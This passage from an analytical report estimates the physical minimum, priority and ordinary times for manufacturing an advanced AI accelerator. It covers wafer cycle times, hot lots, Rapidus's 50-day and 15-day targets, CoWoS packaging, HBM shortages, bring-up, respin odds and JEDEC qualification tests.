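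Figures for whole wafers are broadly consistent with this calculation. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2021 that wafers on advanced processes can take 14 to 20 weeks, or 98 to 140 days. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* that 2-nanometre wafers typically take 120 days. That figure came from a presentation by Rapidus, a Japanese start-up foundry that sells itself on speed and so benefits if its competitors look slow. It is still plausible, since it amounts to 1.2 to 1.5 days per layer.

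A higher figure also comes from Rapidus. Ishimaru, who works there, wrote in a workshop abstract that manufacturing an advanced wafer takes nearly six months. For 100 layers, that would be about 1.8 days per layer, which is within Loke's range. The six-month figure may describe a slower factory or a more complex process than the 120-day figure does. For wafers given ordinary treatment at 3 or 2 nanometres, 120 days is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of about 100 to 180.

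### Why wafers spend most of their time waiting

*Raw process time* is the part of cycle time in which machines are working on the lot. The *X-factor* is the ratio of cycle time to raw process time. In an example in ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2007), a lot takes 1.6 days per layer and the X-factor is 3.2, so its raw process time is half a day per layer and it waits for the other 1.1 days.

jms_embedded, a member of the SemiWiki industry forum, combined typical published values of 1 to 2 days per layer with X-factors of 3 to 5 and got a raw process time of 5 to 16 hours per layer. These are rough figures, but they imply that wafers wait for between two-thirds and four-fifths of their time in the factory.

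Wafers wait because of how factories use their machines. A leading lithography machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so its owner wants it to run almost all the time. Under ITRS's targets, the busiest machines are in use about 94% of the time. But lots arrive at uneven intervals because machines break down and need maintenance, some products take longer than others, and each wafer returns to the same types of machine dozens of times. Keeping a machine almost constantly busy therefore requires a queue of lots in front of it.

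Waits grow quickly as a machine gets busier. In a simple model, one machine takes exactly an hour per lot and the lots arrive at random. If the machine is busy a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is *u*/(2(1 − *u*)) hours. That is half an hour when the machine is busy 50% of the time, two hours at 80%, and almost eight hours at 94%.

Waits in real factories are shorter than in the model, because several identical machines can share a queue and most machines are less busy than the bottleneck. But waits still rise in the same way as a factory approaches full capacity, so accepting slightly less work shortens them quickly. In the model, reducing the load from 94% to 89% cuts the average wait almost in half, while output falls by only about 5%.

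As EmbeddedRelated points out, a factory can easily bring its cycle time close to the minimum by lowering production. Foundries seldom do this because they still have to pay for idle machines, but one could if a customer paid enough for speed.

Grouping wafers into lots also causes waiting, in addition to the time lots spend in queues. Many machines process one wafer at a time, so if each wafer takes 90 seconds, a lot of 25 occupies the machine for about 38 minutes, and each wafer spends 36 of them waiting for the others. The usual definition of raw process time includes this waiting, because it counts from when the machine starts the lot until it finishes. Furnaces and some cleaning machines process several lots together, so the first lot to arrive may have to wait for enough others to fill the machine.

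### Hot lots

A *hot lot* is a batch of wafers that goes to the front of every queue. It usually waits only for a machine to finish its current lot. In the one-machine model with a 94% load, if one lot in twenty is hot, a hot lot waits about half an hour on average and an ordinary lot waits more than eight hours.

The ITRS's 2007 targets for a whole factory were 1.2 days per layer for ordinary lots and 0.47 for hot lots in 2011, the last year in which the targets assumed today's 300-millimetre wafers. The corresponding X-factors (total time divided by raw process time) were 3.05 and 1.2, which implies a raw process time of about 0.39 days per layer for both.

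Factories can cut the time further with "super hot" lots of about five wafers. They reserve machines so that one is free when the lot arrives, and they take fewer measurements. ITRS describes this as the fastest a production line can process a given product. Its target for these lots in 2011 was 0.30 days per layer, and its 2015 edition gave 0.29 for 2026. Both are below the raw process time of a 25-wafer lot because five wafers spend much less time waiting for each other.

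The table applies these rates to 80 and 100 layers.

| Treatment | Days per layer | 80 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lot, ITRS target for 2026 | 1.26 | 101 days | 126 days |
| Hot lot, ITRS target for 2011 | 0.47 | 38 days | 47 days |
| Super hot lot, ITRS target for 2026 | 0.29 | 23 days | 29 days |

Factories have often missed these targets. Loke's figure of 1.5 to 2 days per layer in 2019 was 17 to 56% above the 2015 edition's target for that year. If hot lots exceed their target by the same percentages, they take 0.55 to 0.73 days per layer, or 44 to 73 days for 80 to 100 layers.

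Jalapeño provides a partial check, because its first samples arrived four to six months after tape-out, including the time for masks and packaging. If it took four months, and the dies did not tape out before the complete package, wafer processing must have taken well under 120 days, which suggests the wafers got priority. Six months would be long enough for wafers processed at normal priority.

Companies commonly use hot lots for first silicon, where a few wafers are enough. Using hot lots for volume production would depend on how many priority wafers a factory can process. ITRS's targets are for a factory where 5% of lots are hot and 1% are super hot. In a factory that starts 40,000 wafers a month, 5% is 2,000 wafers. About 60 dies of the largest printable size fit on a wafer, so if half of them work, those wafers would supply 60,000 accelerators a month. OpenAI's first 100 megawatts of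 Jalapeño systems need about 80,000.

One customer probably wouldn't get all of a factory's hot lots, since other companies have urgent products too. But 5% isn't a physical limit. In the one-machine model, if half of all lots are hot, a hot lot still waits less than an hour on average, while an ordinary lot waits almost 15 hours. A foundry could therefore process a large volume of accelerators quickly if it were willing to delay everything else. If every lot were hot, none would have priority, and the average wait would be nearly eight hours.

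Super hot lots are much more limited. The same factory starts about 1,600 lots a month. If 1% of them were super hot lots of five wafers each, they would total only 80 wafers a month, enough for samples or, if half the dies work, about 2,400 accelerators.

### Rapidus's 50-day and 15-day targets

Rapidus wants to make speed its main advantage over larger foundries. According to van Gerven, the company said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2025 that ordinary lots on its 2-nanometre process would take 50 days and hot lots 15.

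For 80 to 100 layers, 50 days is 0.5 to 0.63 days per layer, so Rapidus is promising every customer roughly the speed that other factories give their hot lots. The 15-day target allows only 3.6 to 4.5 hours per layer, which is below jms_embedded's lowest estimate of raw process time and a third to a half below ITRS's target for super hot lots. To meet it, Rapidus would have to shorten raw process time as well as skip queues.

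Its plan is to process wafers one at a time at every step. Many factories already use single-wafer machines for most steps, but they still use furnaces and cleaning baths that process many wafers together. Replacing these would save time because lots would no longer wait for a batch to fill, or queue at the next machine when a large batch finishes.

Ishimaru's workshop slides show a simulation from a 2000 paper by Atsuyoshi Koike, now Rapidus's chief executive. It compares a conventional mix of machines with an all-single-wafer factory, first with 25 wafers per lot and then with 13, and shows reductions in cycle time of up to 60%. Going from 120 days to 50, Rapidus's target for ordinary lots, would be a 58% reduction, close to the simulation's best result.

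Rapidus (2025) says single-wafer processing also lets engineers make adjustments as they go, instead of waiting for a whole batch. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* reports that at advanced nodes it now takes about a year after tape-out to reach a commercially acceptable yield (the share of dies that work). Rapidus hopes to reduce this to three to six months.

The main objection is that a machine that handles one wafer at a time usually has lower throughput than one that handles a hundred. Tom's Hardware notes that this could make production more expensive and even lengthen cycle times. Rapidus can avoid new queues by buying more machines, but that raises the cost of each wafer. According to IRDS, processing wafers one at a time in each machine is already common, but the industry is unlikely ever to move them through the factory one at a time on a large scale.

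Past attempts to speed up factories also give reason for caution. In 2015, the ITRS set a goal of cutting cycle time by 50% and warned that it would be met late. The 2023 IRDS repeated the goal in almost the same words, with the same warning.

Rapidus has come closest to a demonstration in the summer of 2025. Converge Digest (2025) reports that the company had working 2-nanometre transistors by 10 July, 12 days after its first lot entered the factory. METI, Japan's economy ministry, also records that Rapidus made transistors there that month and confirmed that they worked.

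That was fast, but engineers can test transistors before the factory has added most of the wiring layers. The factory was also nearly empty, so the lot didn't have to wait in queues. The result shows that Rapidus can complete some steps quickly, but not that it can finish a whole wafer in 15 days or process ordinary lots within 50 days when the factory is busy.

In November 2026, however, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company's transistors worked but that it was having trouble combining them into SRAM memory cells. Accelerators keep large amounts of data in SRAM, so a process must be able to make it to produce a useful accelerator.

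*Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December Rapidus postponed volume production of its high-performance AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later. The company still plans to start making simpler chips between October 2027 and March 2028. *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (环球网, 2026), which draws on the same report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, adds that TSMC has been making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in steady volume since the summer of 2026.

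Rapidus has not met either of its cycle-time targets on complete wafers in volume, and a company that wanted an accelerator today would need a foundry whose process is already in production. The 15-day figure is a useful indication of what a factory designed for speed might achieve, but it is not a suitable basis for a minimum time that assumes existing factories.

### Minimum, priority and ordinary times

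The table gives three estimates for each stage on a 3- or 2-nanometre process with 80 to 100 layers. The mask row covers only the time until the first masks are ready, on the assumption that later masks arrive before they are needed.

| Stage | Physical minimum | Priority treatment | Ordinary treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape-out to first masks | About 3 days | About 6 days | 11 to 14 days |
| Wafer processing | 17 to 29 days, central estimate 23 | 38 to 73 days, central estimate 50 | 100 to 180 days, central estimate 120 |

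The minimum for masks is the 33 hours of data preparation and writing plus a day or two of chemical processing and inspection. The priority figure is half a mask maker's usual turnaround, on the assumption that it could work that fast by putting the job first. Both estimates are rougher than the ordinary figure, which comes from the surveys, with a few days added for EUV masks.

The minimum wafer processing time ranges from about 17 days (80 layers at 5 hours each) to 29 days (100 layers at 0.29 days each). These times assume small lots that almost never wait, so they are realistic for first silicon but not for tens of thousands of accelerators. The foundry could also prioritize volume production by putting the accelerator ahead of its other products. Otherwise, volume wafers would take the ordinary time, even if the first samples took less than a month.

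## How much time do memory, packaging and production testing add?

After a wafer leaves the factory, an ordinary accelerator needs about ten more weeks of testing and packaging. A foundry could probably cut this to about four weeks for an urgent product. Both figures assume the buyer already has memory in stock or on order, because making it takes more than six months.

### From wafer to finished package

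Testing begins on the uncut wafer. A machine presses fine probes onto the contacts of each die, runs electrical tests and records which dies work. A saw or laser then separates the dies. Testing this early keeps bad dies out of packages, where each one would waste the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mounted beside it. HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

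TSMC packages most large accelerators with CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps for what was then the main variant. The process starts with an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with wiring but no transistors, which connects the processor to its memory. To make one, the factory etches deep holes into a blank wafer, fills them with copper, builds several layers of wiring on top and adds tiny copper pillars tipped with solder.

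Machines then place the processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer and heat it until the solder joins them. They fill the gaps with resin, cure it, cover the dies with more resin and polish the surface flat. Next they grind the back of the wafer until it is about a tenth of a millimetre thick, exposing the copper-filled holes, and add larger solder bumps there. Finally they cut the wafer into units and solder each one to a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to the server's main board.

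Many newer packages use small silicon bridges set in resin instead of one large interposer, but they are assembled in a similar order. A final test then runs the complete package at operating speed and sorts good units from bad.

### Elapsed time for ordinary and priority lots

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of AI hardware, estimates that a processor die spends one to four weeks in wafer testing and dicing, then about eight weeks (six to ten) in CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing. These are assumptions for a model of chip supply, and TSMC has not confirmed them.

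A rough check comes from the electronics-manufacturing news site EMSNow, which reports that a finished chip can take up to 26 weeks, including 14 to 20 for an advanced wafer. That leaves about six weeks for assembly and testing in the slowest case. CoWoS could plausibly take longer because it involves an interposer and HBM, which most chips don't have.

There seems to be no published time for priority lots in CoWoS, so it has to be estimated. In the wafer factory, priority treatment cuts the central estimate from 120 days to 50. If it shortened testing and packaging by the same proportion, they would take about four weeks instead of ten.

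The physical minimum again leaves out waiting. Wafer testing and dicing might take two days for a small lot, mounting the dies one, the resin steps two, thinning and bumping two, and substrate attachment and final testing three, for a total of ten days. These durations are guesses based on the kind of work involved, and a difficult cure or a long test could add several days.

Jalapeño's dates don't help much in choosing between these estimates, because they don't show whether TSMC gave the packaging priority. Priority masks and wafers followed by ordinary packaging would take about 126 days, which is close to the four months at the low end of the range for Jalapeño's first samples.

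Production testing takes little time for one chip but can delay a large order. Testing very often limits the output of factories that assemble and test chips, according to *Simulating Test Program Methods in Semiconductor Assembly Test Factories*, a paper from Intel (DeJong, 2001). Suppose the final test takes half an hour per package, a figure invented for illustration. One test position could then check 48 packages a day, and 80,000 accelerators would occupy 60 positions for four weeks. More testers would shorten this, but the company has to buy them and write the test programs before the chips arrive.

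For the first samples, engineers could skip most wafer testing and package the dies untested. If half the dies were bad, half the packages would be too, which is tolerable for a few dozen samples. At that yield, skipping the tests in volume production would save a few days but waste half the HBM.

### Parts that can be ready before the processor

Wafer testing, dicing, mounting and all later steps must wait for the processor die. The HBM, interposer and substrate can be made earlier, but HBM takes by far the longest. The market-research firm TrendForce estimates that HBM takes over six months from wafer start to final packaging, 1.5 to 2 months longer than ordinary DDR5 memory, according to TweakTown.

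The extra time goes into turning memory dies into a stack. Hsu (2025), in TrendForce slides, lists the steps: etching holes through the silicon, filling them with copper, adding bumps to the front, bonding the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinding the back, adding bumps there, removing the carrier, stacking the dies and sealing them in resin. One bonding method has a longer cycle time because it presses and heats each layer separately.

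If a company orders HBM only when it tapes out the processor, the memory arrives after day 180. With priority masks, wafers and wafer testing, the first processor dies are ready to mount on about day 60, so they wait at least four months for the memory. Memory adds no delay if the company has suitable HBM in stock or due for delivery by day 60.

An interposer is much quicker to make than a processor because it has only a few layers. If it needed ten masks, and the factory took two weeks to prepare the first mask and then 1.26 days per layer, it would take about 27 days. Etching deep holes would add some time, as would making an interposer larger than a single exposure can print. It should still be ready well before priority processor wafers. But in the fastest case, with processor dies ready on about day 28, the interposer would need priority too.

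The factory needs the substrate later, because it attaches it only after the processor and memory are on the interposer. If a supplier takes ten weeks to make a new substrate, it would arrive in time with priority wafers and packaging, when the factory would need it a little before day 80. In the fastest case, the factory would need it before day 40, so the substrate would delay the chip by more than a month. Using an existing substrate would avoid this delay, but the new chip would have to fit its contacts and power supply.

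Even if standard memory is in stock, it may not be ready to use with a new chip. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that HBM isn't interchangeable between accelerators, because each type has to pass checks on its contacts, timing and integration with a particular accelerator generation. A design team could reduce this problem by copying the memory interface of a chip that already works with the same HBM. The team would still have to test the new combination, but it wouldn't have to wait for new memory.

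### Custom memory and new kinds of interposer

Each HBM stack sits on a base die, which carries signals between the memory and the processor. Accelerator designers increasingly want to customise this die. TrendForce's *HBM Evolution Outpaces JEDEC Standards* (2025) reports that accelerators now change faster than the industry's shared memory standards. TrendForce (2025) also reported that Samsung was developing custom HBM4 with Microsoft and Meta. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC uses more advanced logic processes for base dies to raise the speed of each connection.

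AI might design a custom base die as quickly as it designs the processor, and the foundry could process both sets of wafers at once. But the memory maker can't finish the stacks until it has the base dies. HBM takes 1.5 to 2 months longer to make than DDR5, which is a rough guide to how long stacking and related steps take. If the base-die wafers came out on day 56, along with the processor wafers, finished stacks would arrive between about day 100 and day 116. Packaging would then start six to eight weeks late. The delay could be shorter if the memory maker had already drilled and thinned its memory dies, and much longer if it had no memory dies to spare.

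New stacks may also have low yields at first. TrendForce (2024) found that earlier eight-layer HBM products needed at least two quarters of learning before yields became stable. A new generation takes longer. SK hynix shipped its first twelve-layer HBM4 samples in March 2025 and planned mass production for the second half of 2026. TrendForce (2026) reported in January that suppliers were still qualifying HBM4. Nvidia caused part of that wait by revising its Rubin schedule and giving suppliers extra time to adjust their memory.

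A new interposer adds little time if it only rearranges the wiring within limits the foundry already supports. A larger or different kind of package can take much longer. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to set the validation conditions for new packages a year before mass production, and that it has cut the development of each CoWoS generation from about two years to one. A chip that needed the next generation could therefore wait a year for its package, even if its wafers took two months. To reach volume production as early as possible, the design should use memory and packaging already in production, even if this makes the chip slower.

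### One package and eighty thousand

A foundry can package one accelerator quickly just by giving it a place in the line, but a large order also needs a lot of capacity. If each package takes *L* weeks to pass through the line and the foundry starts *r* of the customer's packages a week, an order of *N* packages takes about *L* + *N*/*r* weeks. Priority treatment shortens *L*, while *r* depends on how much of the line the customer gets.

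OpenAI's first 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, for example, require about 80,000 accelerators. If 15 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, a reasonable assumption for large accelerators, the order needs about 5,300 wafers. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese reporting, puts TSMC's capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. With 1% of that capacity, OpenAI would wait ten weeks for its first packages and more than six months for its last. Cutting *L* to four weeks would shorten both waits by six weeks. Doubling OpenAI's share would shorten the wait for the last packages by two months but wouldn't change the wait for the first.

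Finished wafers can wait a long time for packaging. In 2023, SemiAnalysis described Nvidia wafers that would sit in a wafer bank at TSMC until there was enough packaging capacity. Making those wafers faster would not have delivered the chips any sooner.

Packaging capacity for a new accelerator is also harder to get than logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. A rich buyer can therefore outbid phone and PC makers for logic wafers, but would have to take CoWoS and HBM mostly from other AI chips. An established company could move its allocation from an old accelerator to a new one almost at once if both used compatible memory, but a newcomer would have no allocation to move.

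Adding packaging lines also takes time. A TSMC executive said the time from final design to mass production and packaging had fallen from seven quarters to three (TrendForce, 2025), so TSMC has to order equipment and start building capacity while the product is still in development. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. If design took a few days, a company would have to use existing lines or wait about as long for new machines as for all of manufacturing.

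### Packaging and memory shortages in 2026

TSMC has expanded its CoWoS capacity quickly. Epoch AI puts TSMC's capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, so 130,000 would be about nine times as much. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2026 is lower, at 90,000 to 110,000. AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 by 2028.

Reports differ on whether this expansion is catching up with demand. In June 2026, Sourceability's *Packaging gap closes as AI supply chain drains MLCC availability* put the shortfall at about 10% and narrowing. But in July TSMC's chief executive called capacity "extremely tight", and in September *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that it was still short, with Nvidia and Apple dominating TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported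 that TSMC was considering raising prices by 20%, though TSMC had not confirmed this. A shortfall of about 10% could explain both the tight capacity and a price increase if the largest customers booked their share early and left others with most of the shortage.

TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found that the shortage had also spread to packaging equipment, substrates and materials. I-Connect007, which carried the same findings, reported that Google had strong demand for its chips but was short of parts because it had been slow to secure them.

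Memory looks harder to obtain than packaging. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported in August that manufacturers had finished much of their negotiation over 2027 supply. A Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”* (鲍), makes the stronger claim that Samsung, Micron and SK hynix had allocated all their DRAM and HBM for 2027, and that buyers typically got 60 to 70% of what they wanted.

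In October, SK hynix said long-term agreements cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as the company could ship. The "sold out" claim includes demand still under negotiation, so some of the later output isn't yet under contract. SK hynix also benefits when buyers expect a long shortage, and its shares had halved since mid-year on fears that AI spending would slow (Ganglani, 2026).

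Memory makers can't simply switch ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. SemiAnalysis says the main obstacle is the machines that make the vertical connections through each die. A chip company that accepts slower memory can use more of the suppliers' output. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia cut the HBM4 bandwidth of its Rubin systems by 13% for this reason. Fast design would help during a shortage, because an AI could design a new accelerator around whatever memory its owner already had.

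### Three estimates for the stage

The table assumes that HBM, interposers and substrates are ready when needed and that the foundry has a packaging line free for the order.

| Stage | Physical minimum | Priority treatment | Ordinary treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer testing and dicing | About 2 days | About 4 days | 7 to 28 days, central estimate 14 |
| CoWoS, final assembly and testing | About 8 days | About 24 days | 42 to 70 days, central estimate 56 |
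| Total | 7 to 14 days, central estimate 10 | 21 to 42 days, central estimate 28 | 49 to 98 days, central estimate 70 |

The ordinary figures come from Epoch AI, and the other two columns are the estimates derived above. As with wafers, the minimum is realistic only for samples, and prioritizing a chip in volume production would require the foundry to delay other accelerators. The totals cover the time until the first packages are finished.

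## Which tests must come before volume production?

Once the first packaged chips arrive, bring-up tests whether the design works at full speed, and qualification tests whether the chips and packages will survive years of use. For an urgent chip, bring-up could take about three weeks, but a fault that needs new masks would add two to three months. The longest standard qualification tests take six or seven weeks, although a company that deploys its own chips could start using them before those tests finish.

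### What engineers check during bring-up

Engineers can prepare for bring-up while the wafers are still in the factory by designing a circuit board for the new chip, writing test programs and rehearsing them on an emulator. hyabc's blog post *Silicon Bring-Up* describes testing a small chip by connecting it to a power supply, an oscilloscope and an FPGA that sends test signals and records the responses.

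hyabc tested the clock generator first, because the rest of the chip depends on it. Next came the scan chain, a test mode that links the chip's storage elements into a long line. Engineers can use it to load any pattern of ones and zeros, run the logic for one clock tick and read out the result. Only then did hyabc test the chip's ordinary functions.

For a large accelerator, engineers also have to tune the connections to the HBM, start the high-speed links to other chips and run real programs across many chips at once. They measure how fast each sample runs at different voltages and temperatures. Wong and colleagues note that companies use such results to decide how to sort working parts into products with different speeds or power limits.

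Some faults first appear at this stage, even after thorough verification. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished product can fail although every block is correct and the software boots on an emulator, because hardware, firmware and power management interact badly under real workloads. Emulators can miss such faults partly because real chips run about 40 times as fast, so they reach rare conditions much sooner.

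AI could greatly shorten the search for a fault's cause. When a program crashes, engineers have to choose measurements that will show whether the chip, the board or the software caused the crash. An AI could compare the chip's behaviour with a simulation, write the next test within minutes and draft a firmware workaround as soon as it understood the fault.

Measurements take time, however fast anyone analyzes the results. If a fault occurs on average once per 1,000 hours of operation, engineers need about 3,000 chip-hours of testing to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That takes 125 days with one sample and 30 hours with a hundred, so a company in a hurry should package many samples. They should come from several wafers, because transistors vary from one wafer to the next.

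Volume production doesn't have to wait for all of this work, since engineers can keep improving the software while the factory runs. Before production starts, bring-up mainly has to establish whether the masks need to change. Google's 22 days from first tested silicon to live use of its first TPU is a reasonable guide for an urgent chip, although a modern accelerator is more complicated. Jalapeño's reported three months of bring-up is a better guide to an ordinary schedule. A rough guess is that the minimum might be about five days, given many samples and no serious faults.

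### Why first silicon usually needs correcting

In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of the 320 respondents who worked on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. That 5% is about 16 people, so given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The sample is relevant to accelerators because many respondents work on processors, GPUs and AI chips.

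The rate used to be much higher. It was about 30% over the previous 20 years (Siemens, *IC/ASIC Verification Results Trends*), 32% in 2020 (Siemens, 2021), and 24% in 2022 (SemiWiki, *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*).

Part of the drop after 2022 may come from a change in who answered the survey. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says the survey recruited people from industry lists until 2022 and has used a commercial sample provider since 2024. The 2024 and 2026 rounds used the same method, so the fall from 14.4% to 5% between them is better evidence of a real decline.

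The survey counts how many versions a project needed before production, and some companies always intend to make more than one, so a 5% success rate doesn't mean that the other 95% of first chips are useless. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, and companies that design chips for their own use often budget for them. OpenAI, for example, made a second version of Jalapeño even though the first could already run large models.

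Logic errors remain a major cause of respins, but Siemens also lists firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Its summary of the 2026 results doesn't give the share of respins for each cause. In the 2020 round, problems with tuning analogue circuits contributed to 41% of respins. In 2022 the leading causes were, in order, logic, analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that in 2024 the share of respins involving logic errors was stable or falling, while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were becoming more common.

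Perfect logic verification would therefore make first-time success much more likely, but not certain. If a new chip had, to use invented odds, a 50% chance of a serious logic error and an independent 40% chance of some other serious problem, it would succeed the first time in 30% of cases, which happens to match the historical rate. Removing every logic error would raise that to 60%.

The specification can also be wrong. Frank Schirrmeister of the chip-design software company Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's article that 70% of respins involve design errors due to changes in the specification, which he takes to mean that somebody misunderstood it. Verification would not catch such an error, but a team might if it could run its software on a complete simulated chip before paying for masks.

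The remaining problems depend on physical details that a logic simulation leaves out:

- **Analogue circuits** generate the clock and drive the fast links to memory and other chips. They work with continuous voltages, so a small error in the foundry's transistor models can cost them speed or make them unreliable.
- **Power delivery** can fail if the voltage sags too far, and the size of the sag depends on the chip, the package, the board and the software together.
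- **Process variation** makes some transistors faster or leakier than others. A design can work on typical wafers and fail on too many of the rest.
- **Package stress** arises because silicon, resin and the substrate expand by different amounts as they warm up. A large package can bend enough to crack a solder joint.

Engineers simulate all of these too, and better AI would probably improve the simulations. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the measurements it is based on, and nobody has measured the new chip in its new package. A design team can reduce the risk by reusing analogue blocks that already work on the same process, leaving wider safety margins, and adding settings that firmware can adjust later. Wider margins make the chip slower or larger, which may be acceptable if it arrives months sooner.

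AI tools have not yet raised the success rate across the industry. In Siemens's 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants used AI for verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across the process. Designs also became more complex over the same period, and the study does not establish why success fell. The decline is therefore weak evidence about what much more capable AI could do.

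Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in first-silicon success by 2024 was especially sharp among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies.

### Nvidia's Blackwell correction

Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, needed a mask change in 2024 even though its logic was sound. Quartz reports that chief executive Jensen Huang said the chip had needed no functional changes. Finance chief Colette Kress, quoted by The Next Platform (2024), said Nvidia had changed the GPU's mask to improve production yield. She also said Nvidia had shipped samples to customers in its second quarter, and she expected production to start rising in the fourth, which runs from November to January.

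A reasonable estimate is that this caused a delay of about three months, though the exact length is uncertain. CRN's *Nvidia* cites press reports of a delay of three months or more, including one that the first Blackwell design would arrive in the fourth quarter instead of the third. According to Quartz, Huang had earlier expected shipments to start in the second quarter. But Fortune (2024) notes that the new date was still within Nvidia's announced range for first shipments, at the late end.

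More logic verification would probably not have prevented this problem. Low yield also leaves some chips usable, unlike a design fault that stops every chip from working. If a correction would raise yield from 30% to 60%, a company that urgently needed computing power could use the first version while the factory made the second. For a few months, it would get half as many working chips per wafer instead of none.

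### The expected delay from respins

A full respin changes the transistor layers, so the factory has to start again with bare wafers. Masks, wafers and packaging then take 84 days with priority treatment (6 + 50 + 28) and 202 days with ordinary treatment (12 + 120 + 70), based on the central estimates from the earlier stages.

A smaller correction changes only the metal layers, the wiring that the factory adds on top of the transistors. Designers often scatter spare logic gates across a chip so that new wiring can connect them if needed. If the company has held back some wafers with finished transistors but no wiring, the factory can complete them with the new masks. A metal-only change can fix many logic errors and some timing problems, but it can't make a transistor larger or move a block.

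There seems to be no published duration for a metal-only respin on a leading process. If the wiring takes half of the wafer's time in the factory, the respin takes 59 days with priority treatment and 142 days without it. Halving the wafer time shortens the priority respin by only 30% because packaging takes just as long.

The expected delay is the probability of each kind of respin multiplied by the time it takes:

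expected delay = *p*ₘ*T*ₘ + *p*𝒻*T*𝒻

Here *p*ₘ and *T*ₘ are the probability and duration of a metal-only respin, and *p*𝒻 and *T*𝒻 are those of a full one. The table adds two weeks to each respin for finding the fault, correcting the design and testing the new samples. The first set of odds follows the survey and gives a 95% chance of a respin, split evenly between the two kinds. The second set is a guess at the odds after near-perfect logic verification, and gives a 20% chance of a metal-only respin and a 10% chance of a full one.

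| | Priority treatment | Ordinary treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Metal-only respin | 73 days | 156 days |
| Full respin | 98 days | 216 days |
| Expected delay at the survey's odds | 81 days | 177 days |
| Expected delay at the improved odds | 24 days | 53 days |

Nvidia's Blackwell was reportedly delayed by about three months, which is close to the priority figures, although it is unclear how many masks Nvidia changed. Wong and colleagues also say that a respin delays the start of high-volume production by months.

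At the improved odds, 70% of projects would lose no time and the rest would lose 73 or 98 days, for an expected delay of 24 days. A correction can also fail, and if every version had the same 30% chance of needing another, the expected delay would rise to about 35 days.

Near-instant design could also reduce this delay by letting a company make several versions of a chip at once. It could tape out three variants with different analogue circuits or safety margins and put the best one into production. If each had an independent 30% chance of needing a respin, the chance that all three would need one would be under 3%. But the variants would share a process and probably a package, so some problems could affect all three. If shared problems accounted for 10 of those 30 percentage points, the chance would be about 11%. Each extra variant would need its own mask set, which costs tens of millions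 of dollars on an advanced process, according to Wong and colleagues. A company might accept that cost to avoid a three-month delay, even though the extra variants may never ship.

### The standard qualification tests

A chip can pass every test in bring-up and still wear out within a year. Metal wires can thin as current pushes atoms along them, insulating layers can break down, and solder joints can crack after many cycles of heating and cooling. Engineers can't wait years for these failures to appear, so they speed up the ageing with heat, voltage, humidity or rapid temperature changes. Texas Instruments' *Reliability testing* explains that such tests make a failure happen sooner, mostly without changing its physics.

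The main standard is JESD47, *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits*, from the industry body JEDEC. The table lists its most important tests for a chip in a plastic or similar unsealed package, based on the 2018 version. JEDEC issued a newer revision in August 2025, so some details may have changed. The time for temperature cycling assumes half an hour per cycle, which could be too fast for a large package.

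| Test | Conditions | Samples | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature operation | At least 125 °C inside the chip, maximum rated voltage | 3 lots of 77 | 1,000 hours (42 days) |
| Early-life failures | Same | Depends on the target failure rate | 48 to 168 hours |
| Low-temperature operation | 50 °C or below inside the chip | 1 lot of 32 | 1,000 hours |
| High-temperature storage | 150 °C, no power | 3 lots of 25 | 1,000 hours |
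| Humidity | 85 °C and 85% humidity, powered | 3 lots of 25 | 1,000 hours |
| Faster alternative for humidity | 110 °C and 85% humidity, powered | 3 lots of 25 | 264 hours (11 days) |
| Temperature cycling | For example, 2,300 cycles between 0 and 100 °C | 3 lots of 25 | About 48 days |

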